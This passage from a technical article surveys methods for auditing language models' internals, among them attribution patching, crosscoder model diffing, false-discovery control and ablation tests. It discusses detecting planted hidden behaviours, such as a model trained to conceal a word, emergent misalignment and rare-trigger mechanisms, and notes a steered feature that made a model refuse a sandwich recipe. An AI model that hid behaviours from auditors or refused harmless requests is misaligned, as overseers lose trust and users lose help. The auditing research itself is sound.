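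$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

In the attention example, the reliability score is about 4, so the procedure would flag the head. But the correction only moves the estimate from −0.02 to −0.10, because the curvature is also tiny where the curve is flat. For large changes like this one, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into several small steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each. In the example, five steps give −0.92, within 5% of the true value.

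With a cut-off of 0.3, the reliability score flagged 40% of 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. It caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off, and the rest were acceptable.

The corrections worked well in some settings and barely worked in others. The table gives the average error on the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The "names" task is to work out which of two people a sentence refers to, and the "facts" task is to complete a factual statement.

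| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The one-step correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M because the patches were too large for it. On factual statements, even five steps left errors of about half the range.

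One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The known circuit for that task has 20 heads, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 would have missed it. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well over the cut-off, and the one-step correction moved it into the top 20, at 12th.

Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the flagged heads in GPT-2 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation. By their definitions, computing a head's reliability score includes computing its one-step correction, so flagging saves work mainly when the correction uses several steps. The correction also takes one forward and two backward runs for each head, whereas patching the head directly gives an exact measurement with one forward run. For a short list of suspect heads, patching may well take less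 computation.

In October 2026, the same two researchers and a third observed that, on a given prompt, the estimates for many neurons err in the same direction (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*). They patched 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each tested layer of Gemma-2-9B to get exact measurements. Some of the 256 were a sample spread evenly over the ranking, and the rest were the neurons with the largest estimates. The team added the sample's median error to the estimate of every neuron they had not measured.

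This reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same running time only on exact measurements of the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B the reduction was 14% to 18%. On Gemma-2-9B, the method also had lower error than Zhang and Wang's earlier corrections at the settings the team tried.

The benefit for screening is smaller than those figures suggest. Both approaches already identified nearly all of the ten largest effects in Gemma, and adding the same number to every remaining estimate barely changes their order. The method mostly improves effect-size estimates for parts that would not have made the shortlist anyway.

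Zhang and colleagues also tried correcting new estimates with errors learned from earlier prompts. On factual statements, this cut the error in the estimate of each head's average effect by 75% to 79%. On the names task with Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because they learned the corrections from heads with unusually large estimates. They leave tests on SAE features to future work.

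### Comparing two models

Every method so far needs a behaviour to score. An auditor who does not know which behaviour to look for can compare the model with another one and examine the differences. A crosscoder does this with a single dictionary of features, trained on the activations of both models as they process the same text. Each feature has one direction in model A and another in model B, and the crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations from that model's directions.

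In a standard crosscoder, researchers decide after training which features belong to one model. They compare the lengths of a feature's two directions:

$$R_A = \frac{\lVert d_A\rVert}{\lVert d_A\rVert + \lVert d_B\rVert}$$

A value of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a value of 1 means that only model A uses it. Training discourages features that only one model uses, because a feature that helps rebuild both models reduces the total error more. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and even the 500 features most specific to Llama averaged only 0.89.

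Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary before training begins. One section is for model A, another for model B, and a third is shared. The crosscoder can use only the shared section and the model's own section to rebuild each model's activations, so it minimises

$$\lVert x_A - \hat x_A(\text{shared},\,A)\rVert^2 + \lVert x_B - \hat x_B(\text{shared},\,B)\rVert^2$$

plus a small term that revives unused features. A feature in A's section gains nothing from being useful to B, which removes the pressure to share.

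The two models can have different designs and even split text into tokens differently. If "1989" is a single token in one model but two tokens, "198" and "9", in the other, the researchers match the two stretches of text and take the activation at the last token of each. This worked for more than 99% of the text samples they checked.

The training data was 100 million matched pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. Collecting the activations took three H100 processors about a day, and training each crosscoder took one processor another day. Describing the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude for each comparison.

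The dictionary had 131,072 features, of which 5% went to each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken then narrowed the two sections down:

| | Qwen only | Llama only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Features in the model's own section | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active at the end of training | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Also had a reliable description | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude as worth examining | 251 | 351 |
| Highlighted for clear effects when steered | 4 | 1 |

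One of the Qwen features concerns alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. When the researchers subtracted the feature, the model gave a more truthful account, and when they added it, the model produced propaganda. The Llama feature concerns American exceptionalism, and adding it made the model assert American superiority. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, the researchers found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals over copyright. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

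The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for. Earlier work on censorship in Chinese models had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features, but they had not known about the copyright difference.

Most of the flagged features were less informative. They responded to subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking, and similar features often appeared in both models' sections. Since Llama and Qwen refused requests about these subjects in much the same way, many of these features probably didn't reflect real differences between the models. Even the features that passed a separate exclusivity test were mostly harmless. A random sample included one for hiking trails in Llama and one for leap years in Qwen.

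### What "high recall" means here

In Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken describe the crosscoder as a "high-recall screening tool". High recall, or sensitivity, means that a tool finds most of what there is to find. If the crosscoder does this, it would be a very good first pass, and the thousands of extra candidates would be acceptable.

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder's recall was measured only in a simulation with 2,048 artificial concepts, each represented by a random direction. Of these, 102 belonged to just one of the two simulated models. The tool recovered more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when its dictionary was too small to hold every concept, but it usually produced more false positives too. There is no list of true differences between the real models, so nobody knows what share of them the tool found. The simulation result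 also does not concern dangerous mechanisms, because the simulated concepts caused no behaviour.

Repeated training gives some indirect evidence. Anthropic reports that the Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. But only three of the runs were identical apart from their random starting point. Those three gave each model 5% of the dictionary, while one of the other two used 1% and the other used 3%. The American exceptionalism feature appeared in two of the three matched runs.

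Narrower features were less stable. The features for Taiwan and Hong Kong each appeared in two of the five runs, and five of the ten kinds of feature the researchers tracked appeared in only one. Some of this variation comes from the smaller sections, which had less room for detail, but the three matched runs also differed. An auditor who trains only one crosscoder will probably miss features that a second would find. Pooling several runs would help, but it would also lengthen the list of features to check.

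A search of the exclusive sections will also miss a dangerous feature that both models have, because that feature belongs in the shared dictionary. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, for example, existed before the fine-tuning, which only made it more active, so a comparison of the two versions might well treat it as shared. Ranking by activation shift catches such a feature because it measures how active the feature is in each model.

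Comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version is generally difficult for crosscoders. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains that narrow fine-tuning changes activations only slightly and on few tokens. A crosscoder can use only a limited number of features at once, and it reduces its error most by using them to represent what the two versions share. The small change that causes the new behaviour contributes little to the error, so the crosscoder tends not to learn it.

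Their remedy makes the difference between the versions a training target. Besides rebuilding both sets of activations, the crosscoder must predict the gap between them, using only the features outside the shared section:

$$\mathcal L_\Delta = \lVert (x_{\text{tuned}} - x_{\text{original}}) - (W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{original}})\,z \rVert^2$$

Here *z* holds the activations of the unshared features, and the two matrices *W* hold their directions in each version. To make the gap easier to detect, the researchers also had each version answer 100,000 ordinary prompts and ran both versions on all the answers.

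They tested this on ten models with planted behaviours, including some with false beliefs, some with emergent misalignment and one that had learned to conceal a particular word. For each model they examined only the three unshared features with the most one-sided directions, and found features that changed the planted behaviour when steered. They found no features with comparable effects using the earlier crosscoders. By default the training text included some of the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor might not have, but leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

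### Comparing the outputs instead

An auditor could skip the internals and ask a language model to compare what the two models write. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Another language model listed the differences within each pair of answers. The team grouped similar differences, had each group summarised as a single hypothesis, and checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

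The direct comparison did about as well as a method based on an SAE. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B with emergent misalignment, both methods showed that the model gave harmful advice. Only the direct comparison showed that its answers were also far shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original model. The direct comparison's findings were generally about behaviour, while the SAE method's were often about symbols. For example, a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, which the SAE method picked up as an increase in pipes and hyphens.

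The result seriously challenges the use of SAEs for reading text, but it is weaker evidence against crosscoders. The SAE belonged to a separate model that read the finished answers, so neither method had access to the internals of the models being compared. Kempf and colleagues chose this set-up because it also works on models whose developers do not release the weights.

Kassem and colleagues found that their crosscoder only matched a simpler internal method, the Activation Difference Lens, which works directly from the differences in activations between two versions of a model, without training a dictionary. They note that the Lens relies on an AI agent to probe the model, while their crosscoder does not. The case for examining a model's internals is therefore stronger than the case for using a crosscoder to do it.

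Kempf and colleagues' other planted model was a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to assume its user is a woman. Neither method detected this. The team later found that the assumption never appeared in the model's responses to their prompts, and few of the prompts were likely to elicit it. They think a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it, but they did not test one.

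A feature can become active when a model reads about a subject, even before anyone asks the question that would bring out the behaviour. The Communist Party feature, for instance, responds to ordinary text about Chinese dissidents. An internal comparison therefore has more chances than a comparison of answers to detect a problem from general text, but the text must still activate the feature. If a mechanism responds only to a rare password, text without that password would not reveal it in either the model's internal activity or its answers.

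Comparing outputs also describes a behaviour without identifying which parts of the model might produce it, so a staged screen of the internals could not start from it directly. But attribution patching lacks such a description, so an auditor could compare outputs to discover a behaviour and then use attribution patching to rank the parts responsible for it. None of these teams has tried this sequence.

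The choice of first pass depends largely on whether the auditor has a reference model, a known behaviour or both. Where a method has no fixed compute requirement, the table gives the compute used in the experiments described above.

| Method | Input | Output | Cost | Reference model? | Known behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Two prompts and a score | Exact effect of each part | One forward run per part | No | Yes |
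| Attribution patching | Two prompts and a score | Estimated effect of every part | Two forward runs and one backward run | No | Yes |
| AtP\* | Two prompts and a score | Estimates with fewer misses | Attribution patching, plus under two forward runs and one backward run per layer | No | Yes |
| Screen–Flag–Fix | Two prompts and a score | Estimates, reliability scores and corrections | Two backward runs per corrected part, or ten with five steps | No | Yes |
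| Correction from exact measurements | Two prompts and a score | Estimates with a shared error removed | Attribution patching, plus 256 exact patches per layer | No | Yes |
| Activation shift | Prompts and an SAE | Change in each feature's activity | One run of the prompts through each model | Yes | No, but prompts that draw it out help |
| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | General text | Features that only one model has | About four processor-days, plus 500,000 queries for descriptions | Yes, of any design | No |
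| Delta-Crosscoder | General text and both versions' answers | Features that fine-tuning changed | Training on about 200 million tokens | Yes, the version before fine-tuning | No |
| Comparison of outputs | Both models' answers to the same prompts | Descriptions of behaviour | 1,000 answers per model, plus a language model to compare them | Yes, of any design | No |

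## Separating real hits from chance and artefacts

However an auditor ranks a model's parts, some harmless ones will score highly by chance. A p-value is the probability that a feature unconnected with the behaviour would score at least as high as the one in question, and researchers usually count a feature as a hit if its p-value is below 0.05. An auditor who tests 32,000 harmless features at that level will get about 1,600 false hits. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) uses a feature dictionary of this size to argue that, unless researchers correct for the number of tests, most of the features they link to a task may be false positives.

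The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For 32,000 features this gives 0.0000016. The chance of even one false hit then stays below 5%, but a real feature needs very strong evidence to pass. A staged screen can tolerate some false hits because later tests will remove them, so it makes more sense to limit the share of false hits on the list.

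### Limiting the share of false hits

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false hits among all reported hits:

$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,\,1)}\right]$$

Here *R* is the number of hits reported and *V* is the number of those that are false. The rate is an average over many repetitions of the screen, so the share of false hits in any one list may be higher or lower.

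Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard way to control it in 1995. The auditor chooses a target rate *q*, sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, and gives the one in position *i* a limit of *iq/m*. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and reports that feature and every feature above it. With eight features and a target of 5%, it works like this:

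| Position | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Reported? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.01250 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.01875 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.02500 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.03125 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.03750 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.300 | 0.04375 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.740 | 0.05000 | No | No |

The third feature exceeds its own limit but is still listed because the fourth is within its limit. Six features would pass without any correction, and only one would pass with the Bonferroni correction.

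To see why the limits work, suppose that all eight features are harmless. A cut-off of 0.025 would then let through 8 × 0.025 = 0.2 of them on average, which is 5% of the four entries on the list. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent, and also for some kinds of positive correlation. SAE features often respond to the same text, so an auditor cannot assume that the tests meet either condition.

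Rare mechanisms face a high bar. If 16 features out of 100,000 are to make the list at a target of 5%, each needs a p-value of 0.000008 or less. A target of 50% raises that limit tenfold, and half the entries on the list would then be false. For a first pass that may still be a good bargain. (The calculation changes if the auditor later pools the data from both stages.)

### The dead salmon

Brain researchers had the same problem with scanners. Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling (*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*). A scan is divided into as many as 130,000 small blocks, called voxels, and the software tests each one for a response. At a significance cut-off of 0.001, about 130 of 130,000 voxels would pass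 by chance.

The researchers used that cut-off and also required at least three voxels to respond together, a common substitute for a proper correction. They found one active cluster in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. Both clusters disappeared when they controlled either the FDR or the chance of any false hit, even when they relaxed the limit to 25%.

Many published studies had used such shortcuts. The team checked 260 brain-imaging studies from the 2008 issues of the journal *NeuroImage*, and 67 reported no correction for multiple tests. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

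### Fake twins

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs accurate p-values, which are hard to calculate for features that overlap. Model-X knockoffs are an alternative that doesn't require p-values. The researcher creates an artificial counterpart, called a knockoff, for each feature and checks whether the real feature predicts the behaviour better than its knockoff.

The twins must imitate the real features so well that swapping any feature with its twin leaves the overall statistical pattern unchanged. The researcher also generates them without looking at the labels, so a twin adds no information about the behaviour. A single classifier then learns to predict the label from real features and twins together, and each feature's score is the difference between two coefficients:

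$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

The first coefficient belongs to the real feature and the second to its twin. If the feature has no connection with the label, the twin is as likely to win as the feature is. The number of twins that win by at least some margin *t* is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant features win by that margin. The researcher chooses the smallest *t* for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\max\left(1,\ \#\{j : W_j \ge t\}\right)} \le q$$

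If 50 features score at least *t* higher than their twins and four score at least *t* lower, the estimate is (1 + 4)/50, or 10%.

Enkhbayar applied this method to Pythia-70M, a small open model, and an SAE with 32,768 features. The task was to predict whether each of 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews was positive or negative. The method needs more examples than features, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 features with the highest average activation. At a target FDR of 10%, 129 features passed. By the formula above, at most 11 twins can have won by the same margin.

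The 10% guarantee depends on the quality of the twins, which Enkhbayar drew from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Unlike SAE features, which are never negative and often exactly zero, Gaussian twins are often negative and almost never exactly zero. If the classifier can exploit that difference, an irrelevant feature no longer has an even chance of beating its twin. Enkhbayar used one random seed and did not check the error rate on features known to be irrelevant.

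Two of the paper's other claims are weaker than they look. Enkhbayar reports that the selected features had scores 5.4 times as large as the rejected ones, but used those same scores to select them. Bennett and colleagues warn about this circularity in brain imaging, because an effect looks larger in the data used to pick it out. Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the tested features carry no relevant signal, but some may carry a signal too weak to detect with 4,096 sentences.

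For an auditor, the bigger concern is that 98% of the dictionary's features were never tested. Choosing the most active features does not bias the error rate, because the selection ignores the labels, but it would exclude a mechanism that responds only to a rare trigger.

The features on even a well-controlled list correlate with a behaviour but may not cause it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to select features for 11 tasks, then intervened on them. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but the overall results support the same conclusion.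 Predictions based on gradients, as in attribution patching, got the direction of an ablation's effect right in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from a probe fitted to the same activations.

They also prove more generally that when an intervention pushes activations in a direction in which ordinary prompts never move them, no statistic from ordinary prompts can determine its effect.

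### Errors that repeat

Collecting more data will rule out chance hits but not artefacts, which recur in every sample. An artefact's p-value shrinks as the data grows, so a correction for multiple tests won't remove it.

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts they had written. In one, for instance, Anna and Paul go to the office, Anna gives the keys to someone, and the model has to answer "Paul". The model failed on 61 of the prompts. They compared the activity of 24,576 features on failures and successes, using Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, which is slightly more lenient than Bonferroni's. They preferred it to Benjamini-Hochberg because a person would read the description of every hit.

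146 features passed even this strict correction. The strongest, #17,491, averaged 10.3 on failures and 0.2 on successes, and its automatic label concerned cryptographic keys. This suggests, but does not show, that GPT-2 confuses two kinds of key and loses track of the names.

The feature was simply responding to the word "keys". The prompts used eight different objects, and 45 prompts mentioned "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of those 45, compared with 19 of the other 255, so the feature's activity coincided with many of the failures. When the researchers removed the feature's contribution, the number of correct answers on the 45 prompts fell from three to two. They note that several features might share the effect, or that it might arise in an earlier layer. When they dropped the 45 prompts, only five features passed instead of 146, but the test was also weaker because only 19 failures remained.

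The researchers then generated new prompts with other random seeds, keeping the model and the SAE the same. In all five runs the model failed on at least 75% of the prompts about keys, but #17,491 was the top feature in only one. The features that replaced it had all been among the top five in the original run, with almost identical scores, so an auditor who had kept those five would have had the top feature from every run. But repeating the audit did not reveal the artefact, because the new prompts also contained the word "keys".

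### Counter-screens for a model

The most drastic counter-screen for a model replaces its weights with random numbers, so that no learned mechanism remains.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) tested a randomised version of BERT, an older language model. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple probe on its activations predicted better than chance whether a sentence was positive. Unlike the salmon's apparent brain activity, this result is probably not luck, because a random network still passes along information about the words in its input, and words such as "awful" are enough to guess the sentiment.

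They propose comparing the trained model with *B* randomised copies, using the p-value

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random copies that score at least as well}\}}{B + 1}$$

In a test with 20 random copies of BERT and 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained model beat random guessing at sentiment, but none was statistically distinguishable from the copies. The middle layers still outperformed the copies at labelling parts of speech. The control therefore removed the sentiment finding but kept the part-of-speech one, as a counter-screen should.

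With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. That is low enough for testing one probe at the 5% level, but not for testing a whole dictionary. For a single feature out of 32,000 to pass at a target false discovery rate of 5%, the auditor would need about 640,000 random copies. The comparison is therefore more practical on a shortlist.

Some interpretability scores don't reliably distinguish trained networks from random ones, as the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues noted. For one common score, a language model writes a description of a feature, then uses it to predict which words activate the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. In many settings,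 the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks. But features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random networks responded to only one or a few. A good description is therefore poor evidence that the model learned the concept, but the range of words that activate a feature may be more informative.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the model intact and randomised part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model's knowledge. Such scores are therefore not enough to establish that an SAE has found the concepts a model actually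 uses.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four types of SAE recovered 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. If SAEs trained on real activations have the same bias, a rarely active mechanism may have no feature of its own, and no correction to the list of features would reveal it.

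A random network is still a weak control for danger because it lacks harmless concepts as well as harmful ones, so features for crime fiction and for fraud would both pass the test. When the auditor has compared two versions of a model, a closer control is a harmless fine-tune, which is the same original model trained for as long and by the same method on innocuous data. Features that shift as much in the harmless fine-tune as in the audited one probably reflect fine-tuning in general. Wang and colleagues had suitable controls, the copies of GPT-4o they trained on correct answers, but did not use them in their ranking. They could have applied the control to the whole dictionary by subtracting each feature's shift in the harmless copies. Rejecting every feature that shifted in those copies would be riskier, since good data can also shift a dangerous feature a little.

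An auditor can run a similar check inside one model by using matched prompts, which differ in whether they trigger the behaviour but are as close as possible in topic, length and wording. In the GPT-2 audit, the researchers would compare failures and successes that mention the same object. Only three of the 45 prompts about keys succeeded, so they would have needed many more successes to separate the effect of the word from the effect of failing.

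In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recommend running a method on random models or scrambled labels and confirming that its results get worse. They list the lack of such checks among the field's common pitfalls.

### New seeds, new features

An SAE starts training from random numbers, so training another with a different seed will produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Llama 3 8B were shared across seeds.

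Other set-ups give very different figures. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features belonged either to a larger group that reappeared in nearly every run or to a smaller group that hardly ever did. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), stability depended on how many features the SAE could use at once. About 64% of features were stable with a limit of 64, 56% with a limit of 128, and almost none with a limit of 256. An auditor therefore needs a figure for the particular SAE in use. Retraining may not always be necessary, because six statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which features would be stable.

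A hit that disappears when the SAE is retrained with a new seed may still be real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them also did much less damage to the model's predictions. Together, though, the unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of activation space, so the SAEs had divided up one real region in different ways. When a hit disappears, it is therefore worth checking whether the new dictionary covers the same region with other features. The smaller effect on predictions is also weak evidence that unstable features are harmless, because an average over ordinary text can hide a mechanism with a rare trigger.

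The same thing happens with circuits, the sets of connections that researchers identify as responsible for a task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits differed in their connections, even between repeated runs on the same kind of token, yet a circuit found with rare tokens also worked on common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

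They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different parts of the model. The same tests detected the difference. Without this positive control, a failure to find separate mechanisms could have meant that the tests were too weak.

### Judging the test itself

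Drug laboratories check a test on known positives and negatives before they screen anything with it. A standard measure comes from *A simple statistical parameter for use in evaluation and validation*, which defined the Z-factor for this purpose. The version for controls, Z-prime, is

$$Z' = 1 - \frac{3(\sigma_p + \sigma_n)}{|\mu_p - \mu_n|}$$

where $\mu_p$ and $\mu_n$ are the average scores of the positive and negative controls, and $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_n$ are their standard deviations. The factor of three allows each group a margin of three standard deviations. A perfect test scores 1. According to *High-throughput assays to identify archaea-targeting nitrification inhibitors*, a good one should score at least 0.5, and a test below 0 is unusable because the two groups overlap.

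For an AI audit, the positive controls could be planted models, which researchers have trained to have a known hidden behaviour, and the negative controls could be clean ones. Suppose that a feature's activation shift averages 0.90 in the planted models, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and 0.30 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Then

$$Z' = 1 - \frac{3(0.08 + 0.04)}{0.90 - 0.30} = 0.40$$

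That falls just short of the laboratory standard. If running more prompts halved both standard deviations, Z-prime would rise to 0.70. But more prompts can reduce only the variation that comes from the prompts, not the variation between the models themselves.

If the planted behaviour is subtler, so that the planted models average only 0.50 with the same spread, Z-prime drops to −0.80 and a drug laboratory would abandon the test. But if the scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off at 0.37 would still catch about 95% of the planted models and wrongly flag about 4% of the clean ones. That would be a useful first pass, so the laboratory rule is stricter than a staged screen needs. Both calculations used the same feature and the same clean models, so a Z-prime value means little without a description of how obvious the planted behaviour was.

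## Confirming a hit by changing the model's internals

Guo and colleagues give a minimal example of a feature with a strong discovery score and no effect. An activation contains two numbers, *p* and *q*, that are equal on every prompt, but the model uses only *q* to choose its answer. A probe on *p* predicts the answer perfectly, yet changing *p* does nothing. More data will not reveal this, because *p* and *q* never differ on ordinary text. The auditor has to change *p*, leave *q* alone and check whether the answer changes.

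Real features are usually less clear-cut. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 small for the names task (deciding which of two people a sentence refers to). Each name had a feature that was far more active when that name was the right answer. On those prompts, ablating the feature reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names by 0.67 on average, from about 3.7. The model still answered 98% of prompts correctly with 15 of these features ablated at once.

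The most selective features were not the most influential. The feature for "Eve" was 165 times as active when Eve was the answer as when she was the other person, but ablating it had an effect of only 0.30. The feature for "Jane" had a ratio of 19 and an effect of 1.16. Munigety compared only ten features, so the negative correlation of −0.56 could be chance. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features stayed active but their average ablation effect fell from 0.89 to 0.42. An auditor who confirms an effect on one kind of prompt therefore can't assume it will be as large on other kinds, even if the feature is active on them.

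### What each test shows

Steering shows that a part of the model can produce a behaviour. If adding a feature's direction makes an honest model lie, the later layers can turn that signal into lies. But without steering, the model may never generate the signal, or may lie through a different mechanism.

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a part of the model. If removing a feature stops the model from lying on a set of prompts, the lying depended on that feature for those prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that another feature might compensate for the removal on other prompts.

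Patching shows whether a part of the model carries the difference between two inputs. An auditor might record an activation while the model lies on one prompt, then copy it into the model's run on a similar prompt that it answers honestly. If the model then lies, the copied activation was enough to change the answer. Unlike steering, patching uses a value that the model computed, so the auditor does not have to choose a strength.

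*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often call a part that passes this test the mechanism, even though other parts might have worked just as well. It recommends patching in both directions. Copying the honest value into the lying run tests whether the lie depends on the part, much as ablation does.

### How a backup hides a cause

Dependence is hard to establish when a model has a spare route to the same behaviour. Imagine a model with a main pathway *A* and a backup *B*, and let *T* be 1 if the prompt contains a trigger and 0 if it does not:

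$$A = 10T, \qquad B = \max(0,\ 9T - A), \qquad S = A + B$$

The model gives a harmful answer whenever the score *S* is above 5.

| Prompt and test | *A* | *B* | Score | Harmful answer? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Trigger, no change | 10 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Trigger, ablate *A* | 0 | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| Trigger, ablate *B* | 10 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Trigger, ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| No trigger, no change | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
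| No trigger, patch in *A* from the trigger prompt | 10 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| No trigger, patch in *B* from the trigger prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Pathway *A* causes the harmful answer, but ablating it leaves the answer unchanged and lowers the score by only 1. An auditor who relied on single ablations would judge both pathways harmless. Patching identifies *A* but misses *B*, whose value on the trigger prompt is zero. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for parts that carry the same signal at the same time. Patching any one of them can flip a decision even when ablating any one of them cannot.

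GPT-2 small behaves much like the toy model. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the right name in the names task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensate. Ablating the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

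Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring each candidate's ablation effect with the main heads in place and again with them removed, then ranking candidates by how much the effect grows. In the toy model, the effect of ablating *B* grows from 0 to 9. On GPT-2, this ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model and 50% for guessing. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in any score computed by testing parts one at a time in the intact model.

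The method needs only two extra runs per candidate on each prompt, but the auditor must already know the main pathway. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the ranking was no better than guessing.

### Ablation as a dose

A drug laboratory tests a compound at several concentrations because one concentration may be too weak to work or strong enough to kill the cells. Ablation has the same problem, since removing a part can be a small change on one prompt and an extreme one on another. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such changes on one scale. They take two matched prompts, such as a true statement and a false one, and set a neuron to

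$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

where *m* is halfway between the neuron's values on the two prompts and $\Delta$ is its value on the second prompt minus its value on the first. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the prompts, and at −1 it takes the other prompt's value.

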